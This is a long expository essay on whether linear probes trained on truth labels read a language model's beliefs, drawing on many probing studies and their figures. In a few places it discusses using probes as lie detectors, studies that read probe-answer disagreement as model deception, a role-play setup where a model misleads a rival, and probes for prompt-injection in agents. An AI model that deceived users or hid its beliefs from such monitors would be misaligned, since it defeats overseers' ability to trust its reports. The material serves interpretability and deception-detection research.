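In practice we don't know $b$, since we don't know what the model believes, so we can't infer much from a score of 90% about how often the probe agrees with the model's beliefs. If the model is also right 90% of the time, they could agree anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. If the model is right 70% of the time, the range is 60% to 80%, and if it is right 99% of the time, the range is 89% to 91%.

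The problem remains as models improve. The range of possible agreement narrows, but agreement is then high mainly because there are so few mistakes. If the model is 99% accurate and the probe 98%, they agree on at least 97% of statements. But the model has only ten false beliefs in the 1,000, and the probe could be reading all of them or none. Kappa is also less useful here. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when both classifiers are perfect, because there are no errors to compare, and that it can't be high when their accuracies are very different.

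The formulas also assume that the model has a belief about every statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can label it false, but if the model has never come across Bissau, it has no belief for the probe to detect. They list the use of true labels as stand-ins for a model's knowledge among three flawed assumptions in the field, and they train probes with a third category, "neither", using invented places such as a city called Staakess. This handles statements the model knows nothing about, but not statements it is wrong about. The statistical guarantee they add to their probe concerns how often its answer includes the true label, rather than what the model believes.

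### What training on true labels rewards

Using the labels to train the probe, and not just to score it, makes the problem worse, because training fits the probe to them.

Suppose a model believes the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which has the label 0. If a logistic regression probe reads the belief and outputs 0.9, its penalty is $-\ln(1-0.9)$, or about 2.3. If it contradicts the model and outputs 0.1, its penalty is about 0.1. Larger errors also change the weights more, because each training step changes them in proportion to the label minus the output, multiplied by the activation vector. That difference is −0.9 for the Sydney statement. It is +0.1 for a true statement that the model believes and the probe also scores at 0.9. The difference is therefore nine times as large for the false belief, even though the probe read both beliefs correctly, and it changes the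 weights in the direction of misreading the false one.

A probe with access only to the model's own tag, "I take this to be true" or "I take this to be false", would minimize its penalty by outputting 0.9 for every statement the model accepted and 0.1 for every one it rejected, because the tag matches the label 90% of the time. The 100 false beliefs would still account for about 70% of its total penalty, so using anything else in the activations that helped identify them could greatly reduce that penalty.

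The 0.9 is the model's success rate on this set of statements, not its degree of confidence. The probe would output the same number whether the model were certain of everything or only fairly sure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad similarly object that an output of 0.5 could mean either that the model is undecided or that the probe can't tell what the model thinks.

### Could the probe simply ignore the model's mistakes?

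A probe trained on true labels may still learn the model's belief, because its only input is the activations. If the model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations may contain nothing that points to Canberra, and then no choice of weights will match the label except by luck. For someone trying to read belief, the true labels are belief labels with 10% of the entries flipped. Machine learning researchers call such errors label noise, and simple classifiers often learn well despite it. The probe would learn the pattern that holds for the other 90%, which is the model's belief, and keep applying it when the model is wrong.

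The best test of this idea is an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which asks whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect labels. The experiment used linear probes on a model from the GPT-4 family and a set of science questions called SciQ. The researchers trained restricted probes, which saw only the first part of each activation vector, and used them to label 13,000 further questions. Then they trained full probes on those labels. A full probe can compute everything a restricted one can, including its mistakes. The full probes learned those mistakes, so they were hardly more accurate than the restricted ones. When the researchers instead took the correct labels and flipped some at random to give the same accuracy as before, the full probe was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to a restricted probe's labels,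 and the full probe learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

In that experiment the labels were false, whereas here they are true but sometimes differ from what the model believes. The mathematics is the same. A probe will learn to correct the model's mistakes if something in the activations predicts where they occur, and will ignore them otherwise. More exactly, a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*).

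Suppose a weak model takes the largest city of any country, state or province to be its capital. Of the 1,000 statements, 140 name a largest city as the capital. The model accepts all 140, but only 40 are true, such as the one about Paris, and the other 100 are false, such as the one about Sydney. It is right about the remaining 860 statements. Its activations probably represent whether a city is the largest, since the model relies on that to judge the statements.

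A probe can use this mark to lower its score for all 140 statements. Logistic regression would bring its output for them close to the share that are true, 40 in 140 or 0.29, so the probe would classify them all as false. Compared with a perfect belief probe, it would match the labels on 100 more statements and miss 40 that the belief probe gets right, for a score of 96% against the labels. But it would be wrong about the model's belief on all 140 statements, which include all of the model's false beliefs and 40 of its true ones. If there had been 250 statements like the one about Paris alongside the 100 mistakes, the output would have settled at about 0.71. The probe would have been less confident about these statements but would still have classified them as the model does. So whether a truth-labelled probe follows the model's belief about Sydney can depend on how many statements like the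 one about Paris the researcher included.

Keeping the probe linear offers some protection. Suppose a model has Norway's seasons reversed, so that it accepts "January is a summer month in Norway" and rejects "January is a winter month in Norway". To match the labels, a probe would have to reverse the model's verdicts, but only for statements about Norway. A linear probe adds up contributions, so it can raise or lower the scores for a whole subject but can't reverse them, unless the activations already contain a number that reverses them. The researchers' advice to use simple probes is therefore sound for mistakes in both directions, but it helps less with a bias in one direction, like the one about capitals.

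A linear probe isn't necessarily simple relative to the amount of data, however. One with 4,096 weights can usually fit a thousand or so training statements whatever their labels, so it can memorise the label of every statement the model is wrong about. Memorising these labels doesn't teach it to recognise new mistakes. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using AI agent sees, a linear probe trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.492, or about chance, on new examples. But the probe has still fitted the old mistakes instead of ignoring them, so the reply works only if the researcher has many more statements than weights or uses a strong penalty on large weights.

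Tests of noisy labels often use random noise, which is the most favourable case for the reply. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets after randomly flipping up to half the labels, and scored them on correct labels. This is a sensible test for a researcher whose data come from users, some of whom answer at random. But a model's mistakes come from its training text and tend to cluster around particular subjects and popular misconceptions.

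There is some evidence that a probe trained on true labels can follow something in the model other than the truth. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) trained probes on 1,200 correct and 1,200 incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the models' own answers to other questions. The probes were better at predicting whether a model would later take back its answer than whether the answer was right. A probe that had learned to detect truth should have done the opposite. However, one set of answers can't tell us how often this happens.

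### Keeping only the statements the model gets right

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by first asking the model about each statement and keeping only the ones it answers correctly. In the example, they would drop the 100 mistakes and train on the other 900. If the model's answers express its beliefs, then its beliefs about the remaining statements are all correct, so training no longer penalises the probe for reading belief correctly.

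For the remaining statements only, $b = 1$, so both limits on agreement become $p$ and the score is exactly the agreement with belief. On all 1,000 statements, a perfect belief reader scored 90% and a perfect truth reader 100%. On the remaining 900, both score 100%, because the 100 removed statements were the only ones on which they differed.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this kind of complete overlap between labels "perfect aliasing". In his experiments, a model is supposed to tell a secret to an ally and its opposite to a rival. When the model is talking to an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so he points out that a probe trained on those conversations to detect the truth is identical to one trained to detect the prescribed answer. We can't determine from the training data which of the two properties the probe detects. The same problem arises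 for a probe trained on statements the model gets right, since we could call its labels "true" or "believed by the model" without changing any of them. Other properties may fit those labels equally well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* mentions coherence and likelihood as possibilities for its own truth probe.

Jayabahu also shows that where two labels are always opposite, a probe's AUROC against one of them is 1 minus its AUROC against the other. This applies to the 100 statements the researcher dropped, because the model is wrong about all of them and its belief is therefore always the opposite of the truth. If the probe scores 0.2 against the truth on those statements, it scores 0.8 against belief. A researcher who saw only the 0.2 would probably conclude that the probe had failed. So it can be reasonable to leave the statements the model gets wrong out of the training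 data, but they should be in the test data.

Filtering can also let in statements about which the model has no belief. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the model knows the answers to 850, has misconceptions about 50, and guesses on the other 100 with an even chance of being right. About 50 of the guesses will be right and pass the filter, so nearly 6% of the 900 remaining statements don't express any belief. Asking each question several times in different words would remove most of these.

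### Labelling statements by the model's own answers

The alternative is to keep all 1,000 statements and replace the true labels with the model's own verdicts. A common way to get a verdict is P(True), which *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses. The researcher gives the model six worked examples, then puts the statement in a multiple-choice question, with A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. If the model gives 0.48 to A and 0.12 to B, the score is 0.8, which a researcher who wanted a label would count as "true".

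For a model that sincerely believes the Sydney claim, the label is now "true", so the probe does better by reading the belief. This solves the problem with training on truth, but the labels now record what the model asserts, which may not be what it believes. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that such answers report belief. They expect a model asked what it believes to produce an answer that suits its training, without looking up an internal record of its own state. They don't think clever prompting can get past this, since everything in the prompt can affect the answer, including the six worked examples.

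The same bounds apply when the labels record what the model says instead of what is true. Suppose the model says what it believes about 950 of the statements and misreports its belief about 50. A probe that predicted its answers perfectly would score 100% on these labels and read none of the 50 misreported beliefs correctly. In general, if $h$ is the share of statements on which the model says what it believes, a probe scoring $p$ above $h$ reads at most $(1-p)/(1-h)$ of the misreported beliefs correctly. This is a serious drawback for a lie detector, which is supposed to compare what the model says with what it believes. If researchers train the detector's probe to predict what the model says, the two will appear to match even when the model misreports its belief.

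We can reduce the problem by asking neutral questions that give the model no reason to lie, as Ren and colleagues do when they define belief. That should be good enough if the only worry is pressure from a user, but the choice of neutral question can still matter. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, then give her real birthplace when asked where she was born. If the separate answers are the labels, the model doesn't believe its first answer. Yet when Yang and Jia let the model keep writing after the wrong answer, it took the answer back in at most 26% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Perhaps the model believed one thing while answering and another when asked directly, in which case a single label per statement can't be right for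 both occasions.

### The case for starting from true beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein know that a high score isn't enough, but they defend testing a method on true beliefs first. They see little point in calling a representation a belief if it is mostly wrong and the model performs just as well anyway. They compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, which draws on the principle of charity that Donald Davidson made central to the philosophy of interpretation. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict the test to settled questions, where $b$ is close to 1, so a low score is very informative. If the model is right about 99% of them, a probe that scores 60% agrees with at most 61% of the model's beliefs, and we can discard it. This seems to me a good reason for putting accuracy first, but charity is an assumption about most of a believer's beliefs and doesn't help us interpret the rest. David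 Lewis's version is more helpful there. In his version, we attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training, which suggests looking for the mistakes someone would make after reading what the model has read.

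## What else could a probe with a high score be reading?

"Paris is in France" is true, and most language models believe it. Geographers also accept it, anyone can confirm it online, and it appears in many texts. A probe that detected any one of these properties would classify the statement correctly, along with most statements in the usual datasets. A rival property is any property other than belief that would give a probe the same score on the same data.

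### Only settled facts make good training data

To build a truth-labelled probe, researchers need statements that the model is in a position to know and that people can label without dispute. Levinstein and Herrmann think the second requirement is harder to meet. It excludes "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment.

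In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark include only cities with more than 500,000 people, in widely recognised countries, whose names no other city on the list shares. One of them, a Spanish speaker, also checked the Spanish–English translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation. These filters are sensible because bad labels would make the results harder to interpret. But each filter also removes statements that people might disagree about, which could help show whether a probe is reading truth or common opinion.

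Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and calls a cow on a beach a camel. With animals the problem is easy to fix, because someone can photograph cows on beaches. With truth, each fix is harder than the last. If the probe might be reading whether most people believe a statement, researchers can add popular misconceptions and have experts label them. But then the probe might be reading whether experts accept the statement. To rule that out, researchers would need correctly labeled statements that experts get wrong. Nobody can supply many of those, and they are also the statements on which a probe would be most useful.

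A probe that reads something else, such as majority opinion, can score higher than one that reads the model's beliefs, for the same reason that a probe that reads truth can. If majority opinion matches the truth labels more often than the model's beliefs do, and the activations carry information about it, training on those labels will favour a probe that reads majority opinion.

### Statements that would separate the rivals from belief

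Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could have tracked and still scored very well on their data. Some are combinations, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true or asserted in textbooks". The table gives six of the main alternatives to belief, some from that list, each with a statement on which it should differ from belief.

| What the probe might be reading | A separating statement | Verdict if it reads the rival | What the model probably believes |
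|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists accept it | "People use only 10% of their brains" | false | true |
| People can easily verify it online | "Julius Caesar sneezed at least once as a child" | false | true |
| It is likely to appear in text | "The city of Paris is not in France" | true | false |
| It is true according to the preceding text | "Paris is in Italy", after the opening of a novel set in an Italian Paris | true | false |
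| Some character believes it | "The keys are in the drawer", after a story in which Ben moves them while Anna is out | true | false |
| The person labelling it judges it true | "Humans have five senses", which one published dataset labels as true | true | false |

The last column assumes that the model has ordinary knowledge but believes the myth about brains. Most of these statements were easy to write, whereas a statement that experts get wrong is nearly impossible to find. A researcher studying belief doesn't need a statement like that, because the model's belief only has to differ from the rival, and it will wherever the model is ignorant or mistaken. But the researcher does need a good reason to think that the last column is right about what the model believes, which is easy to find for the statement about Paris and much harder for the one about brains.

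Training the probe without labels, only for consistency, wouldn't rule out these alternatives, because what most people believe can be as consistent as what is true.

### A reporter that simulates the judge

A probe with a high score could be reading what the labeller would judge to be true. This is the hardest alternative to rule out, because the labeller also decides which of the probe's verdicts count as correct. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To do this well, it may have to represent things the camera can't show, such as whether a thief has been in. People then train a "reporter", which takes the system's internal state as input and answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?", but they can train it only on cases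 where they think they know the answer.

Two different reporters could do perfectly in training. A direct translator would find the system's representation of the diamond and put it into words. A human simulator would predict what a person watching the camera would conclude and report that. If a thief has taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens and the system represents the diamond as gone, the translator would report that it is gone, while the simulator would report that it is still there.

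A probe is a very simple reporter, so it too could be a simulator, which predicts what the labelers would say, instead of a translator, which reports what the model believes. More labels from the same people don't help, because the simulator agrees with them even when they are wrong. It therefore outscores the translator wherever they mislabel a statement that the model judges correctly.

A linear probe could only be a simulator if what a person would conclude were easy to read from the activations. A language model plausibly represents this, because it learned to predict what people write and would do so better by keeping track of what they think. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study from the same year in which Zhu, Zhang and Wang gave models short stories whose main character might or might not have a correct belief. Linear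 probes could accurately decode whether the belief was correct from an all-knowing point of view and whether it was correct from the character's. So a linear probe can read what a character believes, and the role-play study tests the related possibility that a probe follows the part a model is playing. A probe trained on ordinary facts could likewise pick out the labeller's point of view, though these results don't show that it would.

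### The word "not"

The clearest early evidence that a high-scoring probe was reading something other than truth came from negating the test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks, on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model from Meta. They trained the probes on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and the probes scored 81% to 83% on a held-out list of scientific facts. They then negated some of those facts, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, and tested the same kind of probe on the negated sentences.

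| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negated sentences added to training | Negated facts, after training on the originals and on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the probes did worse than chance on the negated facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated fact the same verdict as the original, so it would be right only where it had been wrong before, which is 17% to 19% of the time. A probe that read truth would have stayed at about 80%. The actual scores fall in between, so the probes responded to "not", but far too little. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Scores rose to 53–60%. When they swapped the two subjects, probes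 that scored 72–77% on company statements scored 43–56% on negated company statements, and 57–63% with the extra training.

The experiment has weaknesses as a test of probes in general. It used one model, flexible probes and only layers near the end, whereas later work has mostly found that probes do better on the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark's results in *The Geometry of Truth* suggest that the layer matters a great deal. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction, and their negations separate in the opposite direction. The two directions are at right angles further on and line up in later layers. One explanation they offer is that the early layers represent something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this feature matches the truth label for ordinary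 statements and is the opposite of it for negated ones. Later layers would then represent something more abstract.

If that is right, adding opposite statements to the training data should help, because no probe can use close association to get both kinds right, and in their experiments it did help. Probes trained on statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, even though the two subjects are unrelated. Researchers therefore seem able to remove negation as a rival explanation by using better data and a larger model, but the other explanations on the list would remain.

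### Likely text

Language models are trained to predict text, so their activations are bound to carry information about which words are probable. On ordinary statements, that information is an excellent guide to truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation $r$ between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises.

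| Statements | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Cities and countries | 0.85 |
| Negated cities and countries | −0.63 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 |

The negative figures arise because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model considers "France" the most probable country.

The Geometry of Truth includes a control dataset of 10,000 passages that have nothing to do with factual truth. A smaller model, LLaMA-13B, wrote each passage, which might be the start of a market report on knitwear or a programmer's question about Python. Each one ends with either the token the model considered most likely or its hundredth choice, so a probe trained to distinguish the two endings detects likely text. Such probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements are not reliably the more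 likely ones. Probes trained on true and false statements did well on many subjects, so they must have been using something besides likelihood. The 95% transfer from numbers to Spanish is not the best evidence of this, because a probe for likely text would do almost as well as a probe for truth on the Spanish translations.

Marks and Tegmark say they can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. The control also covers only the probability of a single final token, not how often people assert a claim. That frequency is harder to separate from belief when the model is mistaken, because the texts that make "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a likely sentence would also have led a model to believe it.

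### What came before the statement

Most probing datasets present each statement by itself, but when a probe is used, statements appear within a conversation or document. A belief should respond to relevant parts of that text, but not to a string of random letters. For example, someone who learns that December is winter in New York should become more confident that New York's shortest day is in December.

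Schouten and colleagues tested this on 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo, another open model. They used school science questions with a proposed answer, and captions that might or might not be true of a picture. Before each answer they put relevant premises, the same premises marked "incorrect", premises from elsewhere, premises with the letters replaced at random, or nothing. They divided the change in the probe's reading after an irrelevant premise by the change after the relevant one. This ratio should be close to 0 if the probe is reading a belief, and it is 1 if random letters change the reading as much as a relevant premise does.

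They trained one logistic-regression probe on the science questions without premises, as researchers usually do. Its scores for answers averaged 0.50 when no premises came first. After relevant premises, they averaged 0.78 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones, so the probe did respond to the premises. But random letters had 1.04 times as much influence on the scores as relevant premises, and unrelated premises had 0.90 times as much. Training the probe on answers preceded by premises lowered these ratios only to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios are for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 13-billion one wasn't consistently better.

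The premises marked "incorrect" help test whether the probe reads what the model believes or what the text says. If the model accepted what the text said, denying that New York is in the northern hemisphere should make the right answer less likely than it was with no premises, whereas if it relied on its own knowledge, the denial should make no difference. With the same probe, the reading for right answers averaged 0.59 after a denial, between the 0.50 it gave with no premises and the 0.78 it gave when the text affirmed them. In the later layers of OLMo, the version trained to follow instructions was influenced more by what the text asserted than the base model was. A probe on a chatbot may therefore report partly what the user has just claimed. That could be a real change in the model's belief, since people also defer to what they are told, or a separate record of the conversation, and we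 can't tell which from the readings alone.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A model should have no belief about the location of a city that doesn't exist. To see how probes handle statements about invented places, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote a program that learned which letters tend to follow which in real city names and produced new ones. It produced 500 names, and 219 were left after they checked a database of places and searched the web to remove real places. They did the same for countries, medicines, diseases and ordinary nouns, and tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters.

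One study let ordinary true/false probes abstain when a statement's score didn't clearly fit with those of known true or known false statements. The probes often did not abstain. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe that separated real statements well confidently labelled most statements about invented cities "true" or "false". The same probe also gave confident scores to words in a text that made no claim. In one example, it correctly scored a statement as false at the full stop, then gave a score of 0.95 for true at the question mark of the question that followed.

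If a probe classifies "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as false, that isn't obviously a mistake. Most random pairings of a city with a country are false, so a person who had heard of neither place might reasonably doubt the claim. But the same person should then accept "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate". If a probe classifies both statements as true, or both as false, it can't be reading any sensible belief about them.

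Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-category probe did much better. But every statement in the third category, "neither", contains made-up names, so a probe might identify that category just by spotting unfamiliar words.

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added statements about famous fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Like invented statements, these have no real-world truth value, but the models have read about them. In one experiment, the researchers put 100 invented statements before a question asking whether a true statement was correct. Of the true statements about real cities that the models had called true without this preamble, they no longer called 59% true. With 100 fictional statements instead, the figure was 43%.

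In a second experiment, they changed only the probe's training labels, not the models' input. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one group of other statements relabelled as "true". The table shows how many held-out true statements went from "true" to "not true" after retraining. Random vectors, which resemble activations but come from no text, served as a control.

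| Subject | Invented statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the true statements. Of the word definitions that the probe originally classified as true, 47% changed classification. Dies and colleagues found that invented statements produce activations close to those of real true and false statements, while the activations of fictional statements are further away. Training a probe to classify the invented statements as true therefore moves its boundary into the real ones.

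Dies and colleagues call these changes retractions of belief, but the model's weights and its activations for the test statements were the same each time. A model that took "hoagy" to mean an Italian sandwich before the probe was retrained still did so afterwards, regardless of the probe's new output.

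## What do probes read on statements the model gets wrong?

A model might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia for any of three reasons. It may know nothing about Australian cities and be guessing. It may have a misconception, perhaps because Sydney turns up so often in texts about Australia. Or its activations may carry the right answer, Canberra, while something else in the computation leads it to say "Sydney". A probe that read the model's belief and a probe that read the truth would score the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as follows:

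| Why the model is wrong | Belief reader | Truth reader |
|---|---|---|
| It is guessing | undecided | false |
| It has a misconception | true | false |
| It carries the right answer but says something else | false | false |

A truth probe and a belief probe agree when the model gives a wrong answer but represents the right one internally, so we can't use these errors to tell which probe we have. The two probes disagree only on misconceptions, where the model believes the wrong answer.

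When a model guesses, a probe can appear to detect whether the model's statements are true without having any information about the subject. If the guesses are nearly always wrong, a probe trained on correct labels can reduce its loss by predicting "false" whenever the activations look like those of a guess.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

By 2023 several groups had found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues looked for other explanations in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They tested two small models, GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), on three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exams) and CREAK (true and false claims written by volunteers and paid workers online). The table shows the percentage of correct answers from each method.

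| Questions and model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues then compared how confident the probe and the model were on each question. The pattern they call "deception" (their quotation marks), in which the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The model was right about half the time on CREAK, which is what guessing would give, and they think a better prompt would probably change the results there.

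Elsewhere, most disagreements came from questions where either the probe or the model had low confidence. The probes were also better calibrated, meaning their probabilities were closer to how often they were right. The model did better than the probe on some questions, and averaging the two beat the probe alone in four of the six cases.

The probe also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the original model on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ.

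This study takes truth from the answer key and doesn't measure belief. Its conclusion that most disagreements don't look like lying therefore doesn't depend on what the probe reads, but the claim that models lie does, because a probe that is right where the model is wrong might be reading something the model doesn't believe. Liu and colleagues note that even the "deception" pattern isn't enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

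### Hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, made a stronger claim about newer models, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right, and found that the probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, probing those tokens instead of the last token of the response raised the AUROC for the instruction-tuned Mistral from 0.71 to 0.85.

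They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This made little difference on questions the model mostly got right. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or alternated between two answers, the probe's selections were sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's ordinary answers. The test can't reveal anything about mistakes the model makes in every sample, because the probe can't select "Canberra" if all 30 answers are "Sydney".

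Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, dealt with this by adding the right answer whenever the model failed to produce it. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model mark them. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks the answers:

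$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

One scoring method was a linear probe. The others, including P(True), used only the model's outputs. P(True) here is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average $K$ than any output-based method. The probe did so for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the right answer was not among the model's 1,000 answers.

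One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
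| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe correctly orders all eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so $K$ is 1. The probability of producing each answer orders three pairs correctly, and P(True) orders five. By the definition, Gemma knows the answer perfectly when we use the probe's scores. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe would classify both right answers as false. It gives "Volvo" a score of 0.08, while Gemma, when asked, gives a probability of 0.93 that it is correct. So the probe orders the answers well, but its scores would be poor estimates of how strongly Gemma believes each one.

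The probe's correct training examples were the model's own top answers, so it could have learned to recognise answers the model is likely to give. But that can't explain why the probe ranks answers the model almost never produces above more likely ones. Gekhman and colleagues also argue that ranking answers to one question is better evidence of knowledge than classifying single answers, since a model can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. Their finding that activations contain information missing from the outputs therefore seems sound.

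The probe's scores don't settle whether the model believes the right answer. The study judges truth by a reference answer, and its definition treats the probe as a measure of what the model knows. Perhaps Gemma believes the maker is Volvo Buses and has trouble producing the name. Or perhaps it believes the maker is BMW, and its activations contain a trace of the right answer that it doesn't use. The probe would give the same scores in both cases. If a belief must help determine what the model does, then Gemma's failure to give the right answer in 1,000 attempts is some evidence that it doesn't believe that answer.

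Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, avoid the word "belief" for this reason. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's preferred first token was wrong, they checked whether they could still find the right one in its middle layers. The right token counted as found if it scored higher than every decoy, with up to eight decoys taken from the answers to other questions of the same type. A trained probe found it in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels, which is close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys.

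Two other decoding methods gave 23–42% and 33–43%, but all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures. The estimated amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends considerably on the decoding method. Ruscio and Thompson found evidence that some of this knowledge is usable. In 18 to 45 cases per model, changing only the format and instructions of a question produced the right answer.

### Guesses and confident errors

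None of these studies separates guesses from misconceptions cleanly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by asking whether a wrong answer depended on what the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu because his name and Chicago often occur together. When it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is probably guessing.

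To distinguish these cases, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Then they tested how well various signals distinguished right answers from each kind of error, training a separate probe for each. The table gives the AUROC.

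| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

If the models believe their associated errors, a probe that perfectly tracked belief would score 0.5 on them, and one that perfectly tracked truth would score 1.0. The probes scored 0.57 to 0.69, closer to the score for belief, even though they were trained on truth labels for this kind of error. They did very well on unassociated errors, but so did a count of page views, which uses no information from inside the model. Much of the probes' apparent ability to detect falsehood may therefore come from recognising obscure subjects.

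Cheang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Llama itself to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. It learned to decline in 82% of new unassociated cases, but in only 33% of new associated cases after training on that type. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about, and 1% of answers about the least popular.

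Cheang and colleagues use Wikidata, a public database of facts, as the truth and don't measure belief separately. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the probe reading belief. But an error that comes from a recalled association isn't necessarily a misconception. A model that completes a sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" might say "Honolulu" if asked to check.

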